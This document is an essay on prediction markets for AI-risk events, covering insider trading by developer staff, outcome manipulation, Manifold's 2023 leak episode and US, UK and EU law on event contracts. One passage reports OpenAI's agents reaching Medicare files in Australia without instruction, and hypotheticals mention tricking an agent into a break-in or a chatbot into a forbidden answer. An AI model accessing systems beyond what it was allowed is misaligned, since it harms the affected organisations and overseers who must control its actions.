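Naming large holders would expose a developer that bet on its own safety record, but would do much less to expose its employees, who can trade small sums through their own accounts or a friend's. Employees may know about a failed safety test or a break-in weeks before the public does. An *insider* is someone who trades on such information despite a duty to keep it confidential.

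A few employees also have power over the event. They choose release dates and decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and some of them define the threshold. *Outcome manipulation* means causing, preventing, hiding or relabelling an event to change how a contract resolves.

### Well-timed bets

In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets concerned a product launch or something more serious.

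*Wired* also cited Unusual Whales, a financial data platform that had flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Its criteria included account age, trading history and bet size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI fired Sam Altman as chief executive, a new wallet bet that he would return. It made over $16,000 and never traded again.

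Drew described a similar case from December 2025 in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. A handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total.

These patterns are suspicious, but they don't prove that anyone had inside information. If 500 new accounts each placed one bet at a fair price of 10 cents, about 50 would win by luck, and they would look like insiders to anyone who examined only the winners. A stronger test would also count the new accounts that made large bets and lost.

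The best-documented case at an AI developer is that of a Google software engineer. On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against him for commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The bets were unrelated to AI risk. They were on which people would rank highest in Google's annual list of searches, and he had allegedly looked up the data in an internal tool.

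Prosecutors have evidence beyond the timing of the bets. According to *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), the complaint alleges that the defendant first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to rank first, then placed new bets after internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. Google said that the tool showing this data was available to all its employees, so any of them could have made the same bets.

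The engineer was released on a $2.25 million bond, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was just gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). The charges remain allegations.

Three cases outside the technology industry have gone as far as enforcement by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of event contracts. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) describes the CFTC's actions against a soldier, a White House teleprompter operator and the former congressman George Santos. The soldier also faces criminal charges. He allegedly made a profit of about $410,000 from $33,034, according to the National Law Review.

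| Trader | Subject of the contracts | Profit | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer | Google's most-searched people of 2025 | About $1.2 million (alleged) | Charged in May 2026; sought dismissal in September |
| US Army soldier | The US operation to capture Nicolás Maduro | About $410,000 (alleged) | Pleaded not guilty; still before the court in December 2026 |
| White House teleprompter operator | Words in President Trump's speeches | $107,539 | Settled: gave up the profit, paid a $65,000 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban |
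| George Santos | Whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address | $17,570 | Settled: gave up the profit and paid a $17,500 penalty |

In October, a federal judge refused to dismiss the soldier's case, ruling that a trial must decide whether his trades broke commodities law (Keely, 2026, *Soldier Can't Slip Charges Over Maduro Raid Polymarket Bet*). On 1 December, the judge was considering whether the soldier could cite other people's bets on the same event as evidence that he didn't think he was breaking the law (Brush, 2026, *Judge In Maduro Raid Case Mulls If Other Wagers Relevant*).

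### A leak that insiders tried to hide

An earlier episode on Manifold shows how a market price can reflect some inside information but not all of it. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of several leading AI companies had agreed to sign. On 20 May, someone who knew about the plan opened a market on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month.

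Traders who didn't know about the plan quickly pushed the price from 50% to 10%. People who did know then bought YES. The Center asked the creator to delete the market, because an early leak could have weakened the announcement. He sold his contracts and hid some of the comments, which made other users more curious.

The remaining insiders filled the comments with jokes, and several agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply. The price stayed near 50%, although some traders had seen the statement and knew its release date. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading but unsure of the release date. The day before publication he put the probability at 55%, and lost play money by betting against a May release.

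Outsiders could infer from the market that something was probably coming. But the insiders profited by keeping the price below their own estimate of the probability, and an employee who knew about an AI incident would have the same reason to buy slowly and post misleading comments. The price could then stay at 50 cents for days while the best-informed traders were almost certain of the outcome.

### What an insider adds and what she costs

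Suppose a market on an AI break-in trades at 10 cents and runs on Hanson's automatic market maker, with *b* set at $10,000. An employee learns that a break-in has occurred and that the company will confirm it. If she spends $5,000 on YES, the price rises to about 45 cents, and she makes a profit of about $15,100 when the contract settles. The public gets a warning, perhaps weeks before the company confirms the break-in.

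Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that prediction markets including Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets were a useful "signal". But in the example, the market's sponsor pays the employee's $15,100. A charity that subsidised trading to get better forecasts would in effect be offering a reward for breaching confidentiality.

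In a market without a sponsor, other traders pay. Suppose someone quotes prices on an event with a 10% chance, and a fraction $\mu$ of the orders she receives come from people who know the outcome. The other orders are equally likely to be to buy or to sell. If she wants to break even on an order to buy YES, she has to charge the probability of the event given that somebody wants to buy, which is

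$$\frac{0.1\left(\mu+\frac{1-\mu}{2}\right)}{0.1\mu+\frac{1-\mu}{2}}.$$

If a tenth of orders come from insiders, the market maker charges about 12 cents for a YES contract and pays 8.3 cents for one. If half do, she charges 25 cents and pays 3.6. The wider gap costs ordinary traders money, and some will leave, which raises the insiders' share of orders and widens the gap again.

Bets can also give staff reasons to keep quiet. An employee who hasn't finished buying YES gains from a delay in the company's announcement. A colleague who holds 20,000 NO contracts gains $20,000 if the announcement misses the deadline. Either might be able to slow an investigation by a few days, which would leave the public worse informed than if neither could bet.

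If staff trades reveal test results through a public market price, the developer also has reason to share those results with fewer people. Those who lose access may include safety researchers who might have spotted a problem. This would weaken the internal checks that the market is meant to supplement, though the harm is hard to measure.

### The misappropriation rule

US commodities law allows some trading on private information. The main federal provision, CFTC Rule 180.1, forbids fraud and deception in trading. As Legal 500 explains, the rule doesn't oblige traders to reveal everything they know before they trade. A grain company, for example, can generally trade on what it knows about its own harvest.

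Trading on private information is generally unlawful if the trader deceptively obtained or used it in breach of a duty of trust to its source, which is called *misappropriation*. An OpenAI employee who secretly bet on OpenAI's test results would fit this definition, because the results belong to her employer and she has agreed to protect them. Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) argues that the theories used against the soldier could equally apply to confidential corporate information.

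The misappropriation rule alone would probably not stop a developer from selling contracts on its own incidents, because a company doesn't breach a duty to itself by using its own information. The developer would still be liable for misleading statements or price manipulation. Similarly, an employee who traded with her employer's permission might not be deceiving anyone to whom she owed a duty.

It's also unsettled whether the law covers every trade. The Google engineer allegedly used Polymarket's international platform rather than a US-regulated exchange. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* treats his case as a test of how far the law extends abroad.

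Exchanges have adopted wider bans. Kalshi bars people from trading on an event if they have access to important private information about it, are in a position to get that information, or can influence the outcome directly or indirectly. The ban applies even if the trader breaches no duty, so it would cover a developer trading for itself. It could also cover thousands of employees who never looked at the information. At Google, for example, every employee could use the tool. Polymarket has rewritten its rules in a similar way.

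These bans are hard to enforce. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Kalshi's staff search social media and employment records for links between traders and events. For election markets, they also match traders' names against official lists of paid campaign staff. Kalshi has no complete list to check for AI developers, because they don't have to publish their employees' names. Matching names also wouldn't catch an employee who tipped off a friend.

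A new federal rule may help. On 23 November 2026, the CFTC finalised permanent reporting requirements for event contracts that traders fully fund in advance, replacing temporary ones from 2017. Some requirements take effect 60 days after official publication, and others in July 2027 or later. The National Law Review says an accompanying guidebook covers "trader-identifying information". Neither the National Law Review's account nor CNA's mentions traders' employers, so it is not clear that exchanges will have to record where a trader works.

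If exchanges recorded traders' employers, they could automatically block an Anthropic employee from a contract about Anthropic. They would still miss spouses, contractors with several clients, and anyone using an anonymous account overseas. Employers are also adding their own rules. OpenAI already forbids staff from using its confidential information for personal gain on prediction markets. In September, the National Law Review advised companies to cover event contracts explicitly in their trading policies and to monitor unusual searches of internal data.

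### What a market can know without them

If bans on trading by developers' staff worked perfectly, prices would reflect only what outsiders can learn. Suppose two developers each claim a 2% chance of a serious incident. One is right, but the other has hidden failures that put its true risk at 18%. If only their staff can tell them apart and the staff can't trade, both contracts would trade at about 10 cents, implying a 10% risk. The honest developer would appear to have understated its risk fivefold, and the other's risk would look little more than half as high as it is.

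A market without insiders is therefore better at testing claims about the industry as a whole than claims about one company. It can also help check one company's claims when the developer doesn't control the evidence. Independent researchers can test released models, and security firms can see attacks on their clients, though some of them will also have confidentiality duties. Traders who read a long system card closely may also notice something the developer's summary left out.

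Evidence from Google's internal markets suggests that the people closest to a project were not essential to an accurate price. Members of a project's team and their friends made only about 10% of the trades on that project, and their trades were not systematically profitable. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that a wider group, long-serving engineers at Google's headquarters, were less optimistic and made more money than other traders. But these engineers still worked at Google, where progress towards company goals was common knowledge, so the finding doesn't show that outsiders would do as well.

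### Markets inside the company

A developer could instead let its staff trade in a market it authorises. Employees could then trade on what they know without secretly breaching a duty. The public would benefit only if the developer published the price or sent it to a regulator.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz examined markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a conglomerate that makes basic materials. (Their 2015 published version doesn't name Koch.) The cleanest comparison with experts is at Ford, where staff traded on weekly sales of six vehicle lines over 13 weeks. The market's mean squared error, the average of the squared forecasting errors, was 25% lower than that of the company's official forecaster, which means its typical error was about 13% smaller. With only 78 forecasts, the difference was just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.104).

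The markets were also more accurate than the forecasts that experts at Google and Koch had used to set up the contracts, though the experts may have put less effort into those forecasts. None of the companies paid much for this accuracy. Google's prize budget of $10,000 a quarter was between $25 and $100 per active trader. Koch offered no money but publicised its best traders, and 57 of the 58 people it invited took part.

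Employees were too optimistic, however, which is the error to worry about in a safety market. Google's traders overestimated the chance of outcomes good for the company. Ford's market on whether focus groups would like new car features had much the same problem. Contracts priced below 70 cents paid out substantially less often than their prices implied, and features with mixed support among staff apparently never reached the required level of interest.

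*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the Google data, found that new employees tended to be optimistic and that the optimistic bias was stronger on days when Google's shares rose. It also found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike. Staff at an AI developer that is hiring quickly while its valuation climbs might therefore have a strong optimistic bias, and a hundred traders in one open-plan office would supply fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

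The biases in Google's markets and in Ford's sales markets disappeared by the end of the sample, as experienced traders bet against them and weaker traders dropped out. Those traders got frequent feedback from sales figures and quarterly goals, but traders in a market on serious incidents would get very little. At Google and Koch, contracts priced below 20 cents were slightly underpriced, so staff may underestimate the unlikely events that matter most here.

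Managers can be a bigger obstacle to an internal market than inaccuracy. Dan Schwarz, who ran Google's second internal market, had earlier built a prototype at Waymo, a self-driving car company that began as a Google project. The prototype forecast how engineering projects would affect measures of driving safety. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz recalls a vice-president who said the forecasts would help share safety measures across the company, then objected that his division's goal was to restrict such information. Schwarz found no manager willing to support the market.

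A low market price sometimes leads managers to act. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and its first internal market gave the goal a very low chance. Managers then changed their plans and made the hire that quarter. But Google kept some sensitive projects out of the market, and an AI developer might well do the same with its most dangerous work. Anthropic announced an internal market in 2024 with a "focus on decision-makers", which suggests it was meant for planning rather than as a public check.

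Abaluck suggests that labs give staff seed money they must trade with, which would deal with low participation. If a lab gave 500 employees $1,000 each, they would have $500,000 to trade and a reason to look for mistakes. Requiring everyone to trade would also keep trading from marking an employee as a troublemaker.

The employees' shares would work against the incentive from the seed money, though. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of company stock and could expect to make $50 by raising the price of an incident contract. A 0.0025% fall in the value of her shares would cancel that profit. One small trade might not lower the share price even that much, but colleagues with the same holdings have the same reason to avoid bad news. An outside operator would have to run the market, choose the questions and hide traders' names from management. Otherwise the price could mostly reflect what staff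 thought was good for the company.

### When a trader controls the outcome

Santos had power over the event he traded on, rather than stolen information about it. He traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, and the CFTC found that he made misleading public statements designed to move the price. The chief executive of an AI developer could do something similar by hinting that a model faced delays, buying cheap contracts on an early release, and then releasing the model early.

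Traders already bet large sums on when developers will release models. Polymarket Explorer lists about $5 million in volume and 3,810 traders for a contract on the release date of Google's Gemini 3.0. It also lists a similar market on a new Gemini model, whose rules make official information from Google the primary source for settlement. Some Google employees could therefore know the release date, influence it, and help write the announcement used to settle the market.

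Contracts on capability thresholds give a developer even more control, because the public can't see a model cross a threshold as it can see a product go on sale. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. A contract on whether OpenAI would make that designation by 31 August would have settled NO, even though the company had acknowledged the possibility more than three weeks before the deadline.

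Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose its date with a market in mind. But a trader holding 100,000 NO contracts bought at 60 cents would have made $40,000 with the designation on 1 September, and lost $60,000 if it had come a day earlier. Someone could easily delay an announcement by a day, and the delay would be very hard to prove.

Even if no employee trades, the price of a contract on a developer's declaration partly reflects how willing the developer is to make one, just as late disclosure lowers the price of an incident contract. If a regulator promised to act on the price of the declaration contract, the developer could lower it by becoming known for never declaring anything, which would put more candid companies at a disadvantage.

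A developer can also change the threshold while people are betting on it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment on absolute risk. The judge of a 2025 contract on whether Anthropic would breach its policy would then have had to choose between applying the old text, applying the new text, and refunding everyone. Each choice would have benefited different traders.

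Refunding traders when the definition changes would let a developer cancel an embarrassing market by revising a document. A better contract would copy the definition into its own rules and name an independent evaluator to apply it, whatever the developer did afterwards. If a revision improved the definition, the exchange could open a second contract on the new wording and let the first one run. The policy has reached version 3.4 since February, so the exchange would do this routinely.

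### Paying someone to cause an incident

Outsiders might be able to manipulate an outcome too. Suppose a contract pays if an AI agent breaks into any organisation's computers, and a hacker thinks she could trick an agent into doing so with a 50% chance of success. The contract trades at 10 cents, with *b* at $10,000. She buys YES until the price reaches 50 cents, which costs $5,878. She gains $16,094 if she succeeds and loses her stake if she fails, so her expected profit is

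$$0.5\times 16{,}094-0.5\times 5{,}878\approx \$5{,}108,$$

before the cost of the attack and the risk of prison. That may be too little to tempt a skilled criminal. It could still tempt someone if the event were as trivial as getting a chatbot to produce a forbidden answer, which may cost almost nothing.

The hacker's expected profit grows in proportion to *b*, so a larger market makes the price harder to manipulate but also makes causing the event more profitable. With *b* at $228 million, enough to make one downward push cost a developer as much as a week of lost sales, her expected profit would be about $116 million.

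The difficulty and legal risk of causing the event therefore have to outweigh the possible winnings. Contracts on severe incidents meet this condition better than contracts on minor ones, since shutting down a hospital's computers takes more skill and brings a longer prison sentence than getting a chatbot to produce embarrassing output. People can already profit from harm to a publicly traded company by betting against its shares, so a small incident market may add little temptation. That argument is weaker for privately held companies.

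A cap on holdings can limit how much a trader can win, but it should apply to the number of contracts rather than the money staked. With a $500 limit, someone could buy 25,000 contracts at 2 cents and make $24,500 if each pays out $1. A limit of 1,000 contracts keeps the gain below $1,000 at any price. That limit also leaves well-informed traders little to gain. A trader who correctly values a 10-cent contract at 20 cents could expect to make only $100.

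Sponsors could avoid trading altogether and pay forecasters by a formula that doesn't reward harm. Let *p* be a forecaster's stated probability and let *x* equal 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't. The sponsor pays

$$1{,}000\left(1-(p-x)^2\right)+B(1-x)$$

dollars, where *B* is a bonus for a period without an incident. With no bonus, someone who honestly says 10% expects to receive $910. If she causes the incident and forecasts it with certainty, she receives $1,000, so sabotage earns her $90. A bonus of $100 removes that gain, because her honest forecast is then worth $1,000 as well. To remove the incentive whatever her starting belief, the bonus has to be $1,000.

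The sponsor would have to pay this bonus to every forecaster who might be able to cause an incident, so the cost rises with their number. The formula also can't stop these forecasters from betting on another exchange. The bonus would be a bad way to pay a developer's staff, because it rewards anyone who can keep an incident hidden until the forecast period ends.

### Independent judges and protected reports

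An independent judge can stop a developer from settling a contract by changing a label, but she can't judge evidence that the developer withholds. The rules therefore have to cover cases where she can't reach a conclusion. If an unclear result counts as NO, a developer that wants a low price gains by refusing access. If refusal counts as YES, the developer has a reason to cooperate, but the price then combines the chance of an incident with the chance of a refusal.

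The market could offer two separate contracts. One could pay if the evaluator finds that the model met the definition, with refunds if the evaluator lacks the evidence to decide. The other could pay if the evaluator reports that the developer denied it access, and a rising price on this contract would itself be a reason to question the developer. The evaluator's staff would know the result before anyone else, so they would need the same trading ban as the developer's staff, and someone other than the developer should pay them.

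Protected whistleblowing has clear advantages over betting for an employee who has seen a serious failure. She can give a regulator the test result and explain it, whereas her trade would only move a price, and others might attribute that move to manipulation. A regulator could also pay for verified reports. A $15,100 award would match what the employee in the earlier example made from her $5,000 bet, and she wouldn't have to risk her savings or hope that the company kept its secret while she bought contracts.

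Whistleblower reports still depend on employees trusting the regulator, and an employee who is only mildly worried may have no document to hand over. A market price can reflect mild worries from many people, which is a good argument for having authorised internal markets as well as whistleblower protection. Once a report is public, anyone not barred by a duty or a ban can trade on it. On Manifold in 2023, one signatory of the extinction statement refreshed the web page until the statement appeared, then moved the price from 59% to 92%, apparently 24 minutes before the Center for AI Safety announced the statement on Twitter.

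## Which event contracts the law allows

In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned a prediction market on events in the Middle East called the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped to design. Traders would have bet on economic, political and military conditions in eight countries, and officials would have used the prices as forecasts. The project's website showed sample contracts, including ones on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as betting on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone could trade.

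Most of the planned contracts were on more mundane subjects, but they were cancelled along with the rest. Anyone who funds AI markets today runs the same risk, because one contract on an AI-assisted massacre could turn politicians against a hundred others on court filings and test scores.

### The power to bar a contract

A US exchange doesn't need permission to list a new contract. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, it can certify to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law and open trading the next business day. The Special Rule, which Congress added in 2010, lets the CFTC bar an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest, but only if the contract "involves" one of the *enumerated activities*. These are terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, any activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, and any similar activity that the CFTC adds by regulation.

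According to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, told the Senate that it was meant to stop people profiting from "devastating events". She also wanted to keep bets on events like the Super Bowl out of the futures markets, but sport now makes up most of Kalshi's trading.

The CFTC implemented the Special Rule in 2011 through Regulation 40.11. Mondaq's *The Odds Are In* (2026) points out that one part of the regulation says exchanges "shall not list" contracts involving enumerated activities, while another says the CFTC "may" review them. Exchanges therefore couldn't tell whether the regulation banned such contracts or only exposed them to review. WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the regulation also didn't define the activities.

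The CFTC has twice used this power to bar contracts, both times on elections. In 2012 it barred contracts from the exchange Nadex, and in 2023 it barred Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. Both times it asked whether the contracts "considered as a whole" involved an enumerated activity, and decided that betting on an election was itself gaming. A federal court threw out the Kalshi decision in 2024, ruling that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

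The older approach would have made it hard to list AI contracts. In the Nadex case, the CFTC also objected that nobody could reasonably expect to use the contracts for hedging. A market that checks a developer's risk report exists mainly to inform the public, so it might well have failed that test. A critic could also have argued that a contract on whether California would sue a developer over a hidden break-in involved unlawful activity when considered as a whole.

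The CFTC (2024) then proposed a broader rule that would declare all contracts on any enumerated activity contrary to the public interest. The CFTC (2026) withdrew the proposal in February 2026 under a new chairman, Michael Selig, who dismissed it as a "frolic into merit regulation", meaning that a regulator judges whether a product is worth having.

### What the CFTC proposed in June 2026

Under the replacement, the CFTC would ask in order whether a contract is an event contract, whether it involves an enumerated activity and, if so, whether it is contrary to the public interest. Even a contract on terrorism would remain legal until the CFTC had answered yes to all three questions.

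Under the proposal, a contract involves an activity only if an event within that activity determines who gets paid. In the CFTC's example, a contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but a contract on how much oil passes through the strait does not. A war would change the amount of oil, but the exchange settles the contract on a measurement of commercial shipping.

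Under the same test, a contract on whether someone commits a murder involves unlawful activity, but a contract on the legal response to a crime, such as whether a court convicts the fraudster Bernard Madoff, does not, because convicting someone is lawful.

By the CFTC's reasoning, a contract on whether a developer fails to report an incident as California's SB 53 requires would involve unlawful activity, but a contract on whether the state sues over that failure would not. For activities that are illegal in only some states, the CFTC said it would consider whether the difference in state law bears on the public interest. A breach of the EU's AI Act wouldn't by itself count as unlawful activity, since the Special Rule covers only federal and state law.

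The CFTC read terrorism broadly to include cyberattacks that cause substantial disruption, if they involve coercion or intimidation and have some link to a political or social group or ideology. One of its examples is a state-sponsored or politically motivated cyberattack that shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than 24 hours. That example is hard to reconcile with the proposal's description of terrorism as activity outside the United States. The result is the same whether or not the attack counts as terrorism, because it would be unlawful in New York.

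When a contract involves an enumerated activity, the CFTC would weigh how much useful information the price provides, how far the contract threatens market integrity, and whether the exchange can administer it. It would also apply factors specific to each activity. It declined to revive an older test of whether a contract had an economic purpose, such as hedging.

That helps AI contracts, whose main value is information. But concerns about market integrity would count against many of them, because a developer's staff know far more than other traders about secret tests and undisclosed break-ins.

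The proposal gave the CFTC ten days from listing to open a review and 90 days to finish it. The exchange would receive a statement of concerns by day 15 and could respond or offer to change the contract by day 30. The CFTC could ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review, but the exchange could refuse. If the CFTC issued no order by day 90, trading could continue.

These limits would make it hard to stop some AI contracts. A 60-day contract could pay out before the review had to end. An obscure contract might go unnoticed for months until an attack put it in the news and caused an outcry like the one in 2003. By then the CFTC would have missed its ten-day deadline, though it could still act on other grounds, such as manipulation.

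### The final rule

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule that amends Regulation 40.11 and adds an Appendix F on public-interest reviews. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports a definition of "involve" that matches the one proposed in June. *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (CoinLab, 2026) reports that the limits of 10 and 90 days are also unchanged, and that the CFTC will weigh benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information.

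The examples of Hormuz, Madoff and the New York grid come from the June proposal. They show how the CFTC reasoned about the definition, but they aren't terms of the final rule.

The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, which will be February 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the 2011 regulation stays in force, including its conflicting terms "shall not list" and "may".

### Contracts that are easy to rig

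Many AI contracts will never face a public-interest review, because they don't involve an enumerated activity. Even so, exchanges may list only contracts that are not "readily susceptible to manipulation". CFTC staff reminded exchanges of this requirement in March 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026).

The exchange makes this judgement itself when it certifies a contract. If the CFTC disagrees, it can suspend the listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification, or bring an enforcement action. The CFTC says that, apart from the Special Rule, its authority over self-certified contracts is limited, so a badly designed AI contract could trade for some time before anyone challenged it.

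The requirement is hardest to meet for contracts settled by a developer's own statements, since the developer can choose when to announce that a model is dangerous. An exchange would have a stronger case that a contract meets the requirement if an independent evaluator decided the outcome. It could also cite its ban on trading by people who can influence the event.

The law also complicates the idea of making a developer sell contracts at the probability it reports. The Special Rule applies to "excluded commodities", a term that covers events only if they are "beyond the control of the parties". A developer that sold contracts on its own announcements would control the event, so the Special Rule might not apply, but an exchange would struggle to certify that the contract was hard to manipulate. A contract on a break-in by the developer's agent is less clear, because the developer affects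 the risk without choosing the event.

### Six AI contracts

The table analyzes six possible contracts under the settlement test. Neither the CFTC nor a court has ruled on them.

| Contract pays if | What decides payment | Enumerated activity? | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-enabled attack kills at least ten people | The attack and the deaths | Yes | Public-interest review |
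| An AI agent enters a company's systems without permission | The entry | Probably | Outsiders could cause the event |
| AI causes $1 billion of damage | A measured loss | Probably not, unless the rules require an attack | Showing that AI caused the loss |
| A model scores at least 90% on a benchmark | A published score | No | The developer or evaluator may know or influence the score |
| A developer declares that its model has reached a capability threshold | The developer's statement | No | The developer controls the event |
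| A regulator fines a developer | An official decision | No | Officials may know the decision early |

The attack is the clearest case. It would be unlawful in the United States. Abroad, it could count as terrorism if it had a political or social link, and the June proposal treated any intentional killing of an individual outside the country as assassination. A sponsor could argue that the price would give useful warning, but the sponsor would still be asking the CFTC to approve something close to what Senator Lincoln set out to prevent.

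The agent's entry is harder to classify, because computer crime law is about people. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute, punishes someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. When OpenAI's agents reached Medicare's files in Australia, nothing suggested that anyone at OpenAI had told them to. If nobody intended a break-in, it may not be a crime, though it could still be unlawful under state civil law. An exchange could avoid the question by settling the contract on whether prosecutors bring charges, but the contract would then miss most accidental break-ins.

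A contract on $1 billion of damage resembles the one on oil through the Strait of Hormuz. If it settled on total insurance claims, a crime might cause the losses without the contract involving crime. The CFTC approved futures on catastrophe insurance in 1992, so trading on losses has a precedent. But if the contract paid only for losses from an AI-enabled attack, payment would depend partly on the attack, and the exemption would probably no longer apply.

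A contract on an ARC-AGI-3 score probably isn't about gaming, even though the benchmark consists of game-like puzzles. The June proposal defined gaming as an activity that people typically do for recreation or to entertain others, that has rules, and that has measurable outcomes depending on luck, skill or athletic ability. Developers run ARC-AGI-3 to measure their models. A contract on an AI beating a chess champion in an exhibition match might be about gaming.

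The fine is the safest of the six under the Special Rule because, even if the developer broke the law, a regulator acts lawfully in punishing it, as the court did in the Madoff example.

### Whether distance from catastrophe matters

In the table, the law is strictest about the deadly attack and least strict about the fine. Across these six contracts, it becomes more permissive as events get further from catastrophe, but only because the worst event happens to be a crime and the milder ones mostly aren't.

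Under the Special Rule, a contract on a disaster can face less scrutiny than a contract on a far less harmful event. If an AI system controlling a chemical plant failed and 500 people died, but nobody had broken the law, a contract on that accident would not involve an enumerated activity. A contract on an agent breaking into a university library and reading one file probably would, if the entry was unlawful.

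An exchange could also list a contract closely tied to a catastrophe by settling it on the government's response. A contract on whether the president declares a national emergency after a deadly AI attack would pay only if the attack had happened. On the CFTC's June reasoning, though, it would not involve terrorism, because it would settle on a lawful act of government.

The legal test therefore pushes markets towards contracts on official acts instead of incidents. These contracts are easier to settle but give less information about the risk of incidents. If traders see a 4% chance of a serious attack this year, and expect a regulator to impose a fine by December in half of such cases, a contract that pays $1 if the fine is imposed is worth 2 cents.

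Congress may take some of these decisions away from the CFTC. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, a bill aimed at contracts on death, which then needed House approval. The effect on AI contracts would depend largely on whether a ban covered accidents as well as attacks. A ban on every contract that counts deaths would also rule out the chemical plant contract, but not contracts on break-ins, financial losses or fines.

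### Whether states can call it gambling

All of this assumes that federal law governs the contracts. State regulators argue that prediction markets are illegal gambling businesses that avoid state taxes and let minors take part. The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026) reports that tribal organisations have similar concerns, and that the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. The CFTC answers that event contracts are *swaps*, a kind of financial contract over which Congress gave it exclusive jurisdiction.

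Appeals courts disagree about whether sports contracts are swaps. The Third Circuit concluded that the contracts before it likely were, while the Sixth and Ninth Circuits concluded that those before them likely were not. As The National Law Review's *CFTC Draws the Line Between Event Contracts and “Casino-Style Gambling Products”* explains, the courts said "likely" because they were ruling on preliminary injunctions, not issuing final judgments.

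On 9 October 2026 the CFTC responded by proposing to write event contracts into its definition of a swap. Part of the statutory definition covers payments that depend on an event with a "potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". According to The Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026), the proposal names contracts on sport, politics, culture and weather. A companion rule leaves casino-style products to the states and tribes. A product qualifies only if a licensed gambling business offers it and it doesn't trade on an exchange.

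AI contracts should fit the statutory wording more easily than football contracts do. A billion dollars of damage is an economic consequence by definition, a fine costs the developer money, and a high benchmark score can win customers. Contracts on trivial events, such as a chatbot giving one forbidden answer, would fit the wording less well.

If the states won, exchanges would still have difficulty offering AI contracts. New Hampshire, for example, defines gambling as risking something of value on a future event outside one's control, which would cover most trades in all six contracts. An exchange would then have to check every state's gambling laws before listing a contract that few people might trade. Even a defeat limited to sport would threaten the exchanges' main source of business.

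### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Gambling Act 2005 defines betting to include bets on the likelihood of anything happening, so a company that offers AI contracts to the public generally needs a licence from the Gambling Commission. Since 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority has banned firms from selling ordinary customers *binary options*, financial products that pay a fixed sum or nothing. That ban might cover a contract on a developer's share price, whereas a contract on a break-in looks more like a bet.

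The EU has no common gambling law, so each member state sets its own, and the same AI contract could be legal in one and illegal in another. Polymarket blocked French users from trading in 2024 after France's gambling regulator began to examine it. In Britain and the EU, the main legal question is who may offer the bet, and the event matters less than it does under the US Special Rule.

### Objections to betting on disasters

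A legal contract can still be a bad idea. Many people think it is wrong for strangers to profit from deaths, and the law has sometimes prohibited it. In 1774 the British Parliament banned people from insuring a life in which they had no interest, a practice that had become a form of gambling.

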